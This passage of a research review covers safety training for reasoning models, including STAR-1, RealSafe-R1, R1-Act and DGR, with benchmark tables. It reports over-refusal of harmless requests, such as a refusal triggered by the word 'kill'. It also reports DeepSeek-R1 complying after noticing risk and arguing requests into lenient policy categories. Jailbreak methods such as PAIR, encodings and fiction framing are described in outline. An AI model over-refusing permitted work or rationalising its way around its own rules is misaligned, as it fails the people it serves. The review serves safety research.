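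In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests, and the judge, again given the policy, scores the answers to provide a reward. The judge is not given the trace at this stage, because rewarding the trace directly could teach the model to write deceptive reasoning. OpenAI used the first stage on all its o-series models and added this reward for o1 and o3-mini.

| Score (%), higher is better | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3-mini |
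|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests from real users | 80 | 93 | 90 | 94 |
| StrongReject with the most effective jailbreaks | 37 | 66 | 88 | 75 |
| XSTest, not over-refused | 88 | 98 | 93 | 90 |
| Translating or analysing harmful text that the user supplied | 28 | 72 | 89 | 89 |

For the StrongReject row, Guan and colleagues combined 60 requests with 35 jailbreak techniques and counted, for each request, only the 10% of techniques that worked best. o1 did much better than GPT-4o on this test and also refused fewer harmless requests. But GPT-4o doesn't write a long reasoning trace, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new safety training from the effect of reasoning in general.

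Experiments on a variant of the smaller o1-mini come closer to isolating the effect of the training. Models with safety data in only one of the two training stages scored between a model with none and a model with both. A model that had no safety training but was given summaries of all the policies in its prompt behaved less safely than the fully trained one. In these experiments, safety training did increase over-refusal.

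Guan and colleagues also checked whether the traces refer to the right policy. For requests that the model should refuse, the trained model's traces referred to the right policy 75% of the time, compared with 27% for the model without safety training. For requests that call for a safe completion, the figures were 91% and 21%. The check was lenient, since merely saying that illegal content is not allowed counted as a reference to the policy on illicit behaviour.

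The training carried over to forms of request it had not covered. One test presented each harmful request in several encodings, such as base64, and counted it as refused only if the model refused every version. A model whose safety data contained only unencoded English refused 97% of the requests, compared with 95% for a model trained on the full data and 65% for one with no safety data.

Guan and colleagues mixed ordinary capability data into the fine-tuning, but they did not publish mathematics or science scores with and without the safety data, so their paper gives no figure for the safety tax. OpenAI also kept the training data private, which is one reason Wang and colleagues built an open equivalent.

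### From 529,816 requests to 2,368 examples

Wang and colleagues took 529,816 requests from 18 existing safety datasets. About 84% of the requests came from WildJailbreak and BeaverTails. The datasets overlap a good deal. For example, five draw on the same Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers.

The researchers removed duplicate requests in three passes. The first matched requests that shared a run of words, usually five to eight words long. For large or low-quality datasets, they made the filter stricter by using shorter runs. The second pass compared the words in two requests, giving more weight to rare ones, and treated a similarity above 0.6 as duplication. The third compared sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning, with a threshold of 0.7, which catches paraphrases that share few words. Each pass also removed requests that closely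 resembled questions in the safety tests. These steps left 40,961 requests, 8% of the original number.

GPT-4o then sorted the requests into eight categories: harassment and hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy, and intellectual property. Some requests were harmless or concerned political controversies on which countries differ. Wang and colleagues set aside those that fit no category.

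STAR-1 uses a policy for each category, based on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The privacy policy has a short objective and three rules: refuse to reveal personal information, mask any that appears in the conversation, and otherwise give only public information that doesn't identify anyone. OpenAI's policies are many times longer and define several grades of allowed and disallowed content, so STAR-1's policies offer much less guidance on borderline cases.

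The full-sized DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces and answers with the relevant policy in its prompt. The instructions closely follow OpenAI's and add that R1 should treat the policies as its own memory, presumably so that the trace would still make sense without the policies in the prompt. One request is for help finding witnesses in order to threaten them. In its trace, R1 identifies harassment as the relevant policy and continues, "Section 1 says I should refuse any request that involves attacking or threatening individuals." It then refuses in three sentences.

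At this step, OpenAI's model generated its own training examples, whereas STAR-1's come from R1, which is much larger than the models trained on them. The text is therefore probably less like what those models would generate themselves, and this difference could affect the safety tax.

GPT-4o scored every example from 0 to 10 on the safety of the trace and answer, the relevance of the rules cited, and the soundness of the reasoning. A 10 for relevance required the trace to use the content of the applicable rules and mention no others. Wang and colleagues kept only the 2,368 examples that scored 10 on all three, about 6% of the 40,961. Such a strict filter probably favours requests that plainly fall under one rule, since a close case gives the trace more chances to lose a point.

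### Balancing the final 1,000

Large sources and common categories would dominate a random sample of these 2,368 examples. Wang and colleagues instead removed 1,368 of them one at a time, using a score that depends on how common an example's source and category are. For any one example, let *a* be the share of the remaining examples that come from the same source, and *b* the share that fall in the same category. The discard score *D* is then

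$$D = \begin{cases} a\,b & \text{when } a \ge \bar{a} \text{ and } b \ge \bar{b} \\ 0 & \text{in all other cases} \end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues call this a probability but use it to rank examples. At each step they remove the example with the highest value and recalculate. They do not define the averages marked with bars, which are presumably the mean share of a source (1/18, or 5.6%) and the mean share of a category (1/8, or 12.5%).

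Suppose, with invented counts, that 600 of the 2,368 examples come from BeaverTails and 500 concern crime. A BeaverTails example about crime then has *a* = 600/2,368 = 0.253 and *b* = 500/2,368 = 0.211. Both are above average, so its discard score is 0.253 × 0.211 = 0.0535. If no other combination scores higher, the procedure discards one such example. That leaves 599 examples from BeaverTails and 499 about crime, out of 2,367 in total, and the score of the remaining BeaverTails examples about crime falls to 0.0533.

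If the intellectual property category has 100 examples, a BeaverTails request in that category has a *b* of 0.042. This is below average, so the request's score is zero and it stays, however large BeaverTails is. The procedure removes some of the examples that come from large sources and belong to large categories. The final 1,000 are spread more evenly than the original pool but not uniformly, because some categories had few examples with perfect scores.

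### Safety and reasoning after training

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of five distilled R1 models on STAR-1. They made five passes through the data, with only 40 weight updates in total, at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. Training the 8B model took 45 minutes on eight GPUs.

The safety figure averages scores on StrongReject, WildJailbreak, JBB-Behaviors (100 requests for help with misuse) and 370 toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The reasoning figure averages scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects.

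| Distilled R1 model | Safety before | Safety after | Change | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | +54.5 | 44.2 | 43.0 | −1.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | +47.9 | 60.4 | 57.4 | −3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | +38.9 | 56.3 | 55.2 | −1.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | +31.1 | 70.2 | 68.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | +27.7 | 74.8 | 76.1 | +1.3 |

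Wang and colleagues note that the safety gain shrinks as the models get larger, and they attribute this to the larger models already being safer. The figures closely support this explanation, since training cut the average share of unsafe responses by 85% at 1.5B and by 88% at each of the other four sizes. The dataset was therefore about equally effective at every size.

On StrongReject, all but the smallest model reached at least 99%. Scores on WildChat and WildJailbreak, which contain longer and more varied requests, ranged from 85% to 94%. WildJailbreak was one of STAR-1's 18 sources. Removing near-duplicates of the test questions would not remove the general style of its jailbreaks, so that test is less independent of the training data than the others. None of the four tests includes harmful requests scattered through a long text, but other researchers have since tested STAR-1 on such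 requests.

The average reasoning loss across the five models is 1.1 points. This average gives each test equal weight, so the 30 problems of AIME count as much as the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro. The separate results are therefore more informative.

| Change in points | 1.5B | 7B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | −1.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| MATH-500 | −2.0 | +1.2 | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
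| GPQA Diamond | +4.6 | −4.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | +5.0 |
| HumanEval | −0.6 | −5.5 | −3.6 | −5.5 | +7.4 |
| AIME 2024 | −6.7 | −6.7 | 0.0 | +3.3 | −6.7 |

On MMLU-Pro and MATH-500, the two largest tests, no model's score changed by more than 2 points. The 7B model's average loss of 3.0 points came from the other three tests, and part of it was two fewer AIME problems solved. That average loss has a standard error of about 3 points if the runs before and after training are treated as independent. The 32B model's gain of 1.3 points is even less meaningful.

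The three middle-sized models each lost between 3 and 6 points on both GPQA and HumanEval, which is harder to attribute to chance. The 32B model, however, gained on both. STAR-1's creators reported all these figures, and another group later measured a much larger loss with the same dataset.

### The effect of policies and filtering

To find out why so few examples worked so well, Wang and colleagues trained the two smallest models on three other sets. The first was all 40,000 SafeChain examples, the second was 1,000 of those drawn at random, and the third was 1,000 examples from STAR-1's own pool with an average GPT-4o score of 7.7 instead of 10.

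| Training set | 1.5B safety | 1.5B reasoning | 7B safety | 7B reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 44.2 | 45.4 | 60.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 | 66.1 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 60.6 |
| SafeChain, 40,000 | 71.3 | 40.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 |
| Lower-scored pool, 1,000 | 76.0 | 41.6 | 83.9 | 57.7 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 | 90.3 | 43.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 |

Training on the full SafeChain dataset raised safety by only about 4 points on average over training on a random sample of 1,000 of its examples, though the full set is forty times as large. STAR-1 beat the full set by 21 points and the random sample by 25. Wang and colleagues credit much of this advantage to STAR-1's references to written policies, but the two datasets differ in several other ways. For example, the SafeChain sample contains only about 450 harmful requests, and a weaker model wrote its responses. Wang and colleagues don't report results for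 a version of STAR-1 with the same requests and the same model writing the responses but no policies, which would have tested their explanation directly.

The evidence for filtering is better, because the lower-scored examples share STAR-1's request pool, policies and generating model. Models trained on them were 12 points less safe on average. But safety was one of the three criteria GPT-4o scored, so some of these examples may contain harmful text. The strict filter may have helped more by excluding such text than by selecting better reasoning.

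The same experiment bears on the earlier disagreement about SafeChain's safety tax. After the 7B model was trained on all 40,000 examples, its MATH-500 score rose from 86.2% to 86.6% and its GPQA score fell from 46.0% to 39.4%. The MATH-500 result agrees with Jiang and colleagues' findings and the GPQA result with Huang and colleagues', so both groups could be right, although the GPQA drop is a single result within about one and a half standard errors of zero.

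### Training without the reasoning traces

Wang and colleagues next deleted the reasoning traces from STAR-1 and trained three distilled R1 models, along with ordinary chat models of the same sizes, on only the requests and answers.

| Average safety rate | Before training | STAR-1 | STAR-1 without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 54.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 79.2 |
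| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| Qwen chat model, 1.5B | 81.6 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen chat model, 7B | 80.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| Llama chat model, 8B | 85.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

When trained without the reasoning traces, the reasoning models were less safe by 36.2 points at 1.5B, 14.1 at 7B and 5.1 at 8B. These models have learned to write a trace before answering, and answer-only training gives them no example of a safe one. Wang and colleagues attribute the narrowing gap to size, suggesting that larger models may need less instruction in how to reason about safety. But the gap shrinks by 9 points between the 7B and 8B models, which are close in size and come from different model families. With only three models, the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of model family.

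The chat models did better without the traces, by 0.8, 3.7 and 6.3 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning an unfamiliar style of reasoning disturbed the models' existing safety training.

Answer-only training on GPT-3.5 answers in SafeChain's experiment brought R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 97% on WildJailbreak, while training on STAR-1 without traces brought the same model to only 66%. The amount of training may explain the difference, since SafeChain's experiment used 16 times as many examples, counting repeats. Wang and colleagues report only safety scores for the versions without traces, so their experiment gives no evidence about how answer-only training affects reasoning.

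### Over-refusal and its remedy

Every request in STAR-1 is harmful, so the examples teach a model when to refuse but not when to help. OpenAI's training data, by contrast, included requests that the policy allows. Before any attempt to reduce over-refusal, two STAR-1 models complied with an average of only 68.9% of the harmless requests in XSTest. The published averages match those of the 7B and 8B models, which had refused only 2 or 3% of these requests in SafeChain's tests before safety training. The scoring methods differ slightly, but not enough to explain such a large increase in refusals.

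To correct this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 1,000 harmful requests as a harmless one with similar wording. An example in their instructions changes "How to break into a house?" to "How to break into a locked Excel spreadsheet?" R1 answered the new requests, and GPT-4o scored the responses for safety, quality of reasoning and willingness to help. Wang and colleagues kept the 915 that got full marks on all three and trained models on STAR-1 plus 100, 500 or all 915.

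Adding these examples raised correct compliance on XSTest from 68.9% to 78.1%, reducing over-refusal by about a third. It also lowered the safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%, so the share of unsafe responses rose by more than half, from 6.0% to 9.7%. Average reasoning accuracy went from 56.3% to 57.2%, a change well within the noise.

More than a fifth of the harmless requests still drew at least a partial refusal, possibly because many of the look-alikes were too easy. In one published example, a request to destroy a boss's computer with a virus became a request to send the boss a link with security tips. Almost no model would refuse the second request, so it gives little practice in distinguishing harmful requests from similar harmless ones. Wang and colleagues released the 915 examples separately from STAR-1 so developers can choose their own balance between safety and over-refusal.

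## How long the reasoning in a safe example must be

STAR-1's examples average about 360 tokens, a third of the length of SafeChain's, yet models trained on them are much safer. But the two datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much reasoning an example needs. Three projects from 2025 cover most of the range of lengths. RealSafe-R1 uses full traces by DeepSeek-R1, R1-Act cuts the safety reasoning to a few sentences, and a study at Tsinghua University compares long, short and empty traces directly.

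### RealSafe-R1

DeepSeek-R1 often identifies a request as risky and complies anyway. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give an example in *RealSafe-R1* of a user who wants to hold a large event without the police finding out. R1 mentions the ethical and legal problems in its trace, then recommends encrypted messaging and invitation-only platforms in its answer. They concluded that R1 could recognize the risk but had no clear instruction about how to respond to it.

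They took harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-labelled dataset, and from a set of jailbreaks. R1 answered each one under an instruction to watch for illegal or unethical aims and refuse clearly if it found any. Unlike STAR-1, they did not give R1 a written policy. When they tried including one, R1 sometimes avoided a strict rule by arguing that the request belonged in a more lenient category. They kept only requests that plainly deserve a refusal.

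Zhang, Zeng and colleagues removed every response without an explicit refusal, which left 10,000 examples for direct requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks. They then trained five distilled R1 models for one pass through the data, or about 120 weight updates.

The table gives scores before and after training. The StrongReject columns show a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. PAIR is an automated attack in which a second language model keeps rewording a request until the target complies or the attempts run out. The reasoning column averages scores on MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

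| Distilled R1 model | StrongReject, plain | StrongReject with PAIR | Harmless XSTest requests fully refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 18.0% → 72.0% | 40.8 → 38.8 |
| 7B | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.11 | 8.4% → 88.8% | 59.5 → 58.5 |
| 8B | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.71 → 0.25 | 6.8% → 35.6% | 55.4 → 54.6 |
| 14B | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.72 → 0.15 | 4.8% → 23.6% | 68.0 → 69.1 |
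| 32B | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 4.8% → 18.8% | 71.0 → 69.9 |

The safety gain is large at every size, but the 7B model refused 88.8% of XSTest's harmless requests and 98.0% of its harmful ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues describe the rise in refusals of harmless requests as slight, which is hard to accept given these figures. All 15,000 training examples end in a refusal, and the researchers suggest that the lack of harmless examples may be the cause.

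The reasoning scores hold up better. The published averages rise at four of the five model sizes, but they include gains of 3 to 8 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Without TruthfulQA, the average falls at four of the five sizes, with a mean loss of 0.7 points. LiveCodeBench is the only test on which all five models did worse, by one to six problems out of 166. That loss is small but may be real.

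### Five risky patterns in safe responses

RealSafe-R1's instruction to R1 matters a great deal. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) first tried the simpler method of letting R1 respond as usual and keeping the safe responses. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and used a classifier called ReasoningShield to check both the reasoning trace and the answer. They then trained R1-7B on 1,000 of the approved responses and 100 answers to harmless requests. Training reduced the PAIR attack's success rate only from 66% to 54%.

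To find out why, they read the traces and identified five patterns that could teach unsafe habits. The examples in the table are invented, and all respond to a request for a story in which a character called Max explains how to get into a neighbour's flat unseen.

| Risky pattern | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of safety awareness | The trace never recognises the request as harmful | "Max should go through each step so the scene is convincing." |
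| Strong vacillation | The trace weighs up whether to provide the harmful content | "This could help a burglar, but it's fiction, so maybe I can include the method." |
| Weak vacillation | The trace rejects the harmful content but considers keeping the harmless framing | "I won't give a method, but I can still write Max's speech." |
| Harmful additions | The trace gives away useful details while discussing the danger | The trace explains which locks are easiest to open, as a reason for caution |
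| Inconsistency | The answer contradicts the trace's conclusion | The trace decides to refuse, and the answer describes the method |

OpenAI's o3 model then labelled the responses for these patterns. The ReasoningShield classifier had greatly reduced most of them, but the share of responses with weak vacillation had doubled from 33% to 66%. This share rose only because the classifier discarded many of the other responses and kept these, since a refusal in character contains nothing harmful.

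Zhang, Loye and colleagues tested the effect with three training sets of 250 examples each. After R1-7B was trained on responses that ReasoningShield had approved, 45% of attacks on it succeeded. Removing examples with any of the other four patterns did not lower this rate, but also removing those with weak vacillation lowered it to 21%. Learning to accept a jailbreak's framing apparently also makes a model more likely to provide the requested content.

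Filtering this strictly would discard most of the responses, because only 6.6% were free of all five patterns. The researchers instead rewrote the instruction to R1, telling it to refuse immediately, to consider no alternative way of fulfilling a harmful request, even as fiction, and to begin the answer with "Sorry". Across four models, PAIR attacks succeeded 13% of the time after training on the resulting responses, compared with 63% after training on R1's ordinary safe ones.

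### Long, short and empty traces

The same study then tested whether the examples needed long reasoning. For the short version, GPT-4o wrote a brief trace before each refusal. For the template version, it marked each of eight categories of harm, such as violence and privacy, "yes" or "no". A final version paired an empty think block with a fixed one-line refusal.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained R1-7B, R1-8B, the 32B distilled Qwen model and Qwen3-14B on 1,000 examples of each type, always with the same 100 harmless examples. The table averages the results over the four models. The unsafe response rate is the percentage of responses that Llama-Guard flagged on 50 harmful questions, asked plainly, with persuasive rewording, and with the PAIR jailbreak attack. The reasoning tests are MATH-500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench.

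| Training examples | Average length in tokens | Unsafe responses | Reasoning | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.8 | 64.8 | 2.0 |
| R1, no safety instruction | 566 | 40.8 | 64.0 | 1.8 |
| R1, RealSafe-R1's instruction | 435 | 11.5 | 65.1 | 5.5 |
| R1, improved instruction | 397 | 5.7 | 62.7 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o, short | 155 | 6.8 | 63.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o, template | 176 | 4.2 | 64.1 | 9.3 |
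| Fixed refusal, empty trace | 17 | 31.5 | 56.0 | 4.8 |

Short and template traces protected the models about as well as traces more than twice as long. The gaps of one to three points between these three versions are too small to rank them, since all the attacks start from the same 50 questions. Zhang, Loye and colleagues compared the texts and found the same basic steps in each. The longer traces mainly added other readings of the user's intent, such as that the user might just be curious, and these rarely changed the verdict.

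The long and short traces also came from different models, with R1 writing the long ones and GPT-4o the short ones. On R1-7B, replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the short traces raised the share of unsafe responses from 7.3% to 14.7%, and replacing R1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro for the long ones raised it from 6.7% to 14.7%. The choice of model to write the traces therefore mattered more than the choice between 155 and 397 tokens.

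Leaving out the reasoning had uneven and sometimes severe effects. R1-7B became no safer, while Qwen3-14B became very safe but fell from 63.9% to 25.9% on LiveCodeBench. The 32B model fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500. STAR-1 also reports that deleting the traces made small reasoning models much less safe. A published failure may explain why safety training of this kind can fail. When the model did not recognise a request as harmful, it filled the think block with ordinary reasoning and complied.

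Reasoning accuracy stayed close to the original level, except that the improved instruction lowered R1-8B's accuracy by 5.3 points on average, including 7.4 on MATH-500. But that model scored only 63.8% on MATH-500 before training, compared with 91.3% in the RealSafe-R1 paper at the same sampling temperature. An error in extracting the model's answers could have affected its scores both before and after training.

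An ablation on R1-7B tested the effect of the 100 harmless examples, which are XSTest requests with R1's ordinary long answers. Including them raised the rate of unsafe responses to attacks from at most 2.0% to between 4.0% and 7.3%, but cut refusals of harmless requests from as much as 54.7% to 12% or less. Accuracy in mathematics and code stayed close to the original level with or without the harmless examples, so they don't explain why it was preserved. The results probably overstate the reduction in refusals, because the 150 requests used to test over-refusal also come from XSTest.

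Learning rate had a larger effect on reasoning. Zhang, Loye and colleagues tried rates from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ and got the best balance of safety and reasoning at 5 × 10⁻⁶. Higher rates made the models less safe and much worse at reasoning. Huang and colleagues had used a rate ten times the best one, which may account for part of the safety tax they measured.

The study also retested the released STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 models, and its results change the picture of both.

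| Model and training data | Unsafe responses | Unsafe with PAIR | Reasoning | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, STAR-1 | 18.7 | 42.0 | 58.9 | 34.0 |
| 7B, RealSafe-R1 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 58.3 | 36.0 |
| 7B, improved instruction | 6.7 | 12.0 | 58.9 | 6.7 |
| 32B, STAR-1 | 19.3 | 46.0 | 70.6 | 12.4 |
| 32B, RealSafe-R1 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 72.3 | 16.0 |
| 32B, improved instruction | 3.3 | 8.0 | 73.4 | 7.3 |

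STAR-1 prevented every unsafe response to a plain request but offered much less protection against PAIR. Length does not explain this, because its examples are nearly as long as those written under the improved instruction. The mix of requests is a more likely reason, since jailbreaks make up a third of RealSafe-R1's examples and all the harmful requests in the improved set. The refusal rate on harmless requests for RealSafe-R1's 7B model is far below the 88.8% reported in its own paper, but the two figures for the 32B model are close. The two studies used different subsets of XSTest and perhaps different counting rules, so the exact rate at 7B is uncertain.

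### R1-Act's three steps

Kim and colleagues (2025) reduced the safety reasoning to a single sentence in *R1-ACT*. Each trace restates the request, assesses whether it is harmful, and only then works towards a solution. They describe the dataset as 900 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The released version appears to be slightly smaller, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* counts 859 harmful and 100 harmless ones.

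Each request comes from SafeChain, and the opening step is the first sentence of the trace that R1-70B wrote for that request. GPT-4o adds the assessment, which starts with "I think this instruction is". All other wording in the table is invented.

| Step | Mild request: where to buy something to weed a garden | Harmful request: help with spreading a false disaster warning |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | "Okay, so I need to find a shop that sells weeding tools." | "Okay, so the user wants people to believe in a disaster that isn't happening." |
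| Assess its harm | "I think this instruction is not harmful because it concerns ordinary gardening." | "I think this instruction is harmful because a false warning could cause panic." |
| Reason to a solution | Several sentences on garden centres, tools and weedkillers | A fixed sentence stating that no further consideration is necessary |
| Answer | A full answer | Left empty |

R1-70B writes the solution and answer for harmless requests. For harmful ones, In and colleagues left out the answer to save training time, after pilot experiments showed no loss of safety. In their published examples, the trained models still add a normal refusal. The average training example has 171 tokens, and training the 8B model took 90 minutes on one GPU.

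The comparison of R1-Act with STAR-1 used StrongReject, WildJailbreak and JBB-Behaviors, with two judges. A small Llama chat model judged whether each response complied with the harmful request, and GPT-4o judged whether it was unsafe. The reasoning score is the average of the scores on GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and HumanEval. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Complied (Llama judge) | Unsafe (GPT-4o judge) | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning |
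|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B, none | 74.6 | 86.7 | 1.2 | 36.1 |
| R1-1.5B, STAR-1 | 22.7 | 20.8 | 66.0 | 40.0 |
| R1-1.5B, R1-Act | 9.7 | 10.4 | 52.8 | 36.3 |
| R1-7B, none | 79.1 | 76.3 | 0.4 | 72.6 |
| R1-7B, STAR-1 | 22.3 | 11.0 | 33.2 | 71.2 |
| R1-7B, R1-Act | 17.1 | 17.9 | 30.4 | 69.5 |
| R1-8B, none | 79.4 | 65.1 | 0.4 | 58.1 |
| R1-8B, STAR-1 | 17.5 | 4.7 | 22.0 | 56.0 |
| R1-8B, R1-Act | 9.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 59.8 |
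| R1-14B, none | 75.1 | 65.7 | 1.6 | 74.4 |
| R1-14B, STAR-1 | 18.7 | 6.1 | 12.0 | 74.8 |
| R1-14B, R1-Act | 11.1 | 7.0 | 15.6 | 74.6 |

In and colleagues put the first judge's results in their main text, where R1-Act wins at every size. GPT-4o, whose results are in an appendix, rated STAR-1 safer at three of the four sizes. The judges may disagree because STAR-1 tends to redirect the user. When a user asked for help with an earthquake hoax, its trace included a plan to explain the real seismic risks, which one judge could count as compliance and the other as safe.

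R1-Act does little harm to reasoning in these tests. Only R1-7B lost accuracy on average, by 3.1 points, mostly because it solved 12 fewer HumanEval problems and two fewer on AIME. R1-Act has a much larger effect on how often models refuse harmless requests. R1-7B went from refusing almost none to refusing three in ten, including one about stopping a Python process, apparently because it contained the word "kill".

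### Whether models already know what is harmful

In and colleagues explain R1-Act's success by arguing that reasoning models already know which requests are harmful but do not use that knowledge while solving a problem. They asked R1-7B and R1-8B to classify 50 harmful and 50 harmless WildJailbreak requests, and both models did about as well as ordinary chat models of similar size. The researchers then put an instruction before each request, telling the model to decide whether it was harmful before responding. Without any training, this cut R1-7B's average compliance with harmful requests from 80.2% to 54.6%, and R1-8B's from 82.7% to 51.0%.

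The models have some knowledge that they don't use by default. But telling them to check is not enough, because they still complied with more than half of the harmful requests when told to.

R1-Act's ablation also fits this explanation poorly. With the three-step traces but no harmless examples, R1-7B refused 77.6% of harmless requests, compared with 45.2% after training on plain refusals. If the assessment step only put existing knowledge to use, the model should have recognised most of these requests as harmless. Instead, it learned to treat most of them as harmful. Adding the 100 harmless examples cut these refusals to 30.4% but raised compliance with harmful requests from 4.1% to 17.1%. The examples therefore also teach the model how to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The assessment step seems to protect reasoning, since plain refusals lowered R1-7B's average accuracy from 72.6%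 to 55.8%, while the three-step traces lowered it only to 69.8%.

The best evidence for longer traces based on written policies comes from a later, harder test. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained four newer models on each dataset and tested them on 2,500 difficult harmful requests. STAR-1 reduced compliance on three of the models, while R1-Act reduced it on only one, Qwen3-8B. That model's compliance fell from 86.9% to 57.0% with R1-Act and to 41.0% with STAR-1. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, both datasets increased compliance, from 26.5% to 54.6% with R1-Act and to 71.7% with STAR-1.

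STAR-1 made the other three models safer than R1-Act did, but they also refused more harmless requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused 45.5% of them after training on STAR-1 and 37.8% after R1-Act. A tenth of R1-Act's examples are harmless, while STAR-1 has no harmless examples. In R1-Act's ablation, that tenth alone changed R1-7B's compliance by 13 points, more than the difference between R1-Act and STAR-1 on that model under either judge. Much of STAR-1's extra safety could therefore come from its lack of harmless examples rather than from its longer traces or its policies.

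*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that training on policy-based traces raised a Mixtral model's safe response rate on StrongReject jailbreaks from 51% to 94%, compared with 67% for conventional safety training. These results show that including policy-based reasoning helps, but not how long it must be, because they don't compare long traces with short ones.

Complex requests may still need more analysis. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a small Qwen3 model's reasoning traces consisted of safety-related sentences. On the hardest of three levels of jailbreak, these sentences made up 24.8% of the tokens in traces that led to a refusal and 6.4% in those that led to compliance. It is unclear whether the extra safety reasoning caused the refusals, because once a model is going to refuse, there is little else for the trace to cover.

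Chen and colleagues found that cutting the traces of untrained R1 models from 1,024 tokens to fewer than ten steadily reduced unsafe responses to StrongReject. On WildJailbreak, shortening the traces helped little until they were extremely short. These were ordinary problem-solving traces, so the result is better evidence about the danger of reasoning towards an answer than about the value of reasoning about safety.

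Wei and colleagues also tested this more directly by using reinforcement learning to reward safety reasoning that suits the complexity of the request. When they rewarded only the final response, jailbreaks from WildJailbreak succeeded against the small Qwen3 model 22.3% of the time. Adding the reward for suitable reasoning lowered this to 15.8%. The judge gives no reward for an overlong analysis of a simple request, so the improvement supports matching the reasoning to the request rather than making every trace longer.

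## Training examples in the model's own words

In the main safe-reasoning datasets, from SafeChain to R1-Act, large models wrote most of the text that smaller models learned from. Huang and colleagues had already suggested that safety data might damage reasoning less if it resembled the trained model's own writing. Two projects from early 2026 built on this idea, one by having the model rewrite existing safety examples and the other by having it write new ones. Both report a smaller safety tax, although other things change besides authorship, and the training settings also have a large effect.

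### The distribution-gap hypothesis

The distribution gap is the difference between the text in a training set and the text the model would produce. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar text changes the weights more, and the model uses the same weights for mathematics, so a wide gap should cause a large safety tax. If this is right, training on the same refusals in more familiar words should reduce reasoning ability less.

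A developer can't simply train a model on its usual responses to harmful requests, because many of them are harmful. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (February 2026), Yingsha Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the model safe text to rewrite, a method they call Distribution-Grounded Refinement (DGR).

The method starts from an existing dataset of requests *x*, traces *r* and answers *a*. The model that is about to be trained receives each trace with an instruction *p_r* to express it in its own words, and each answer with a similar instruction *p_a*:

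$$\tilde r \sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid r, p_r), \qquad \tilde a \sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid a, p_a)$$

Some rewrites fail. The model may reason on without ever finishing, so Xie and colleagues reject any rewrite that exceeds 5,000 tokens. It may also comment on the task, with a phrase such as "here's a rewrite", and training on such text could teach it to discuss its instructions instead of following them. A keyword list catches these cases. If a rewritten trace or answer fails either check, the original takes its place. With *r\** and *a\** for the versions that remain, the loss is

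$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DGR}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(r_i^*, a_i^* \mid x_i)$$

This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss applied to different text. The loss includes the request *x*, but the model isn't given *x* when it rewrites, so its paraphrase of a refusal may differ from how it would refuse that request.

### Results on s1.1-7B

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the s1.1-32B model in Huang's experiment. They used the original and rewritten versions of three datasets. The safety rate in the table is the average across JBB-Behaviors, StrongReject and WildJailbreak. The harmful score comes from BeaverTails, and lower is better.

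| Training data | Average reasoning | GPQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Safety rate | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
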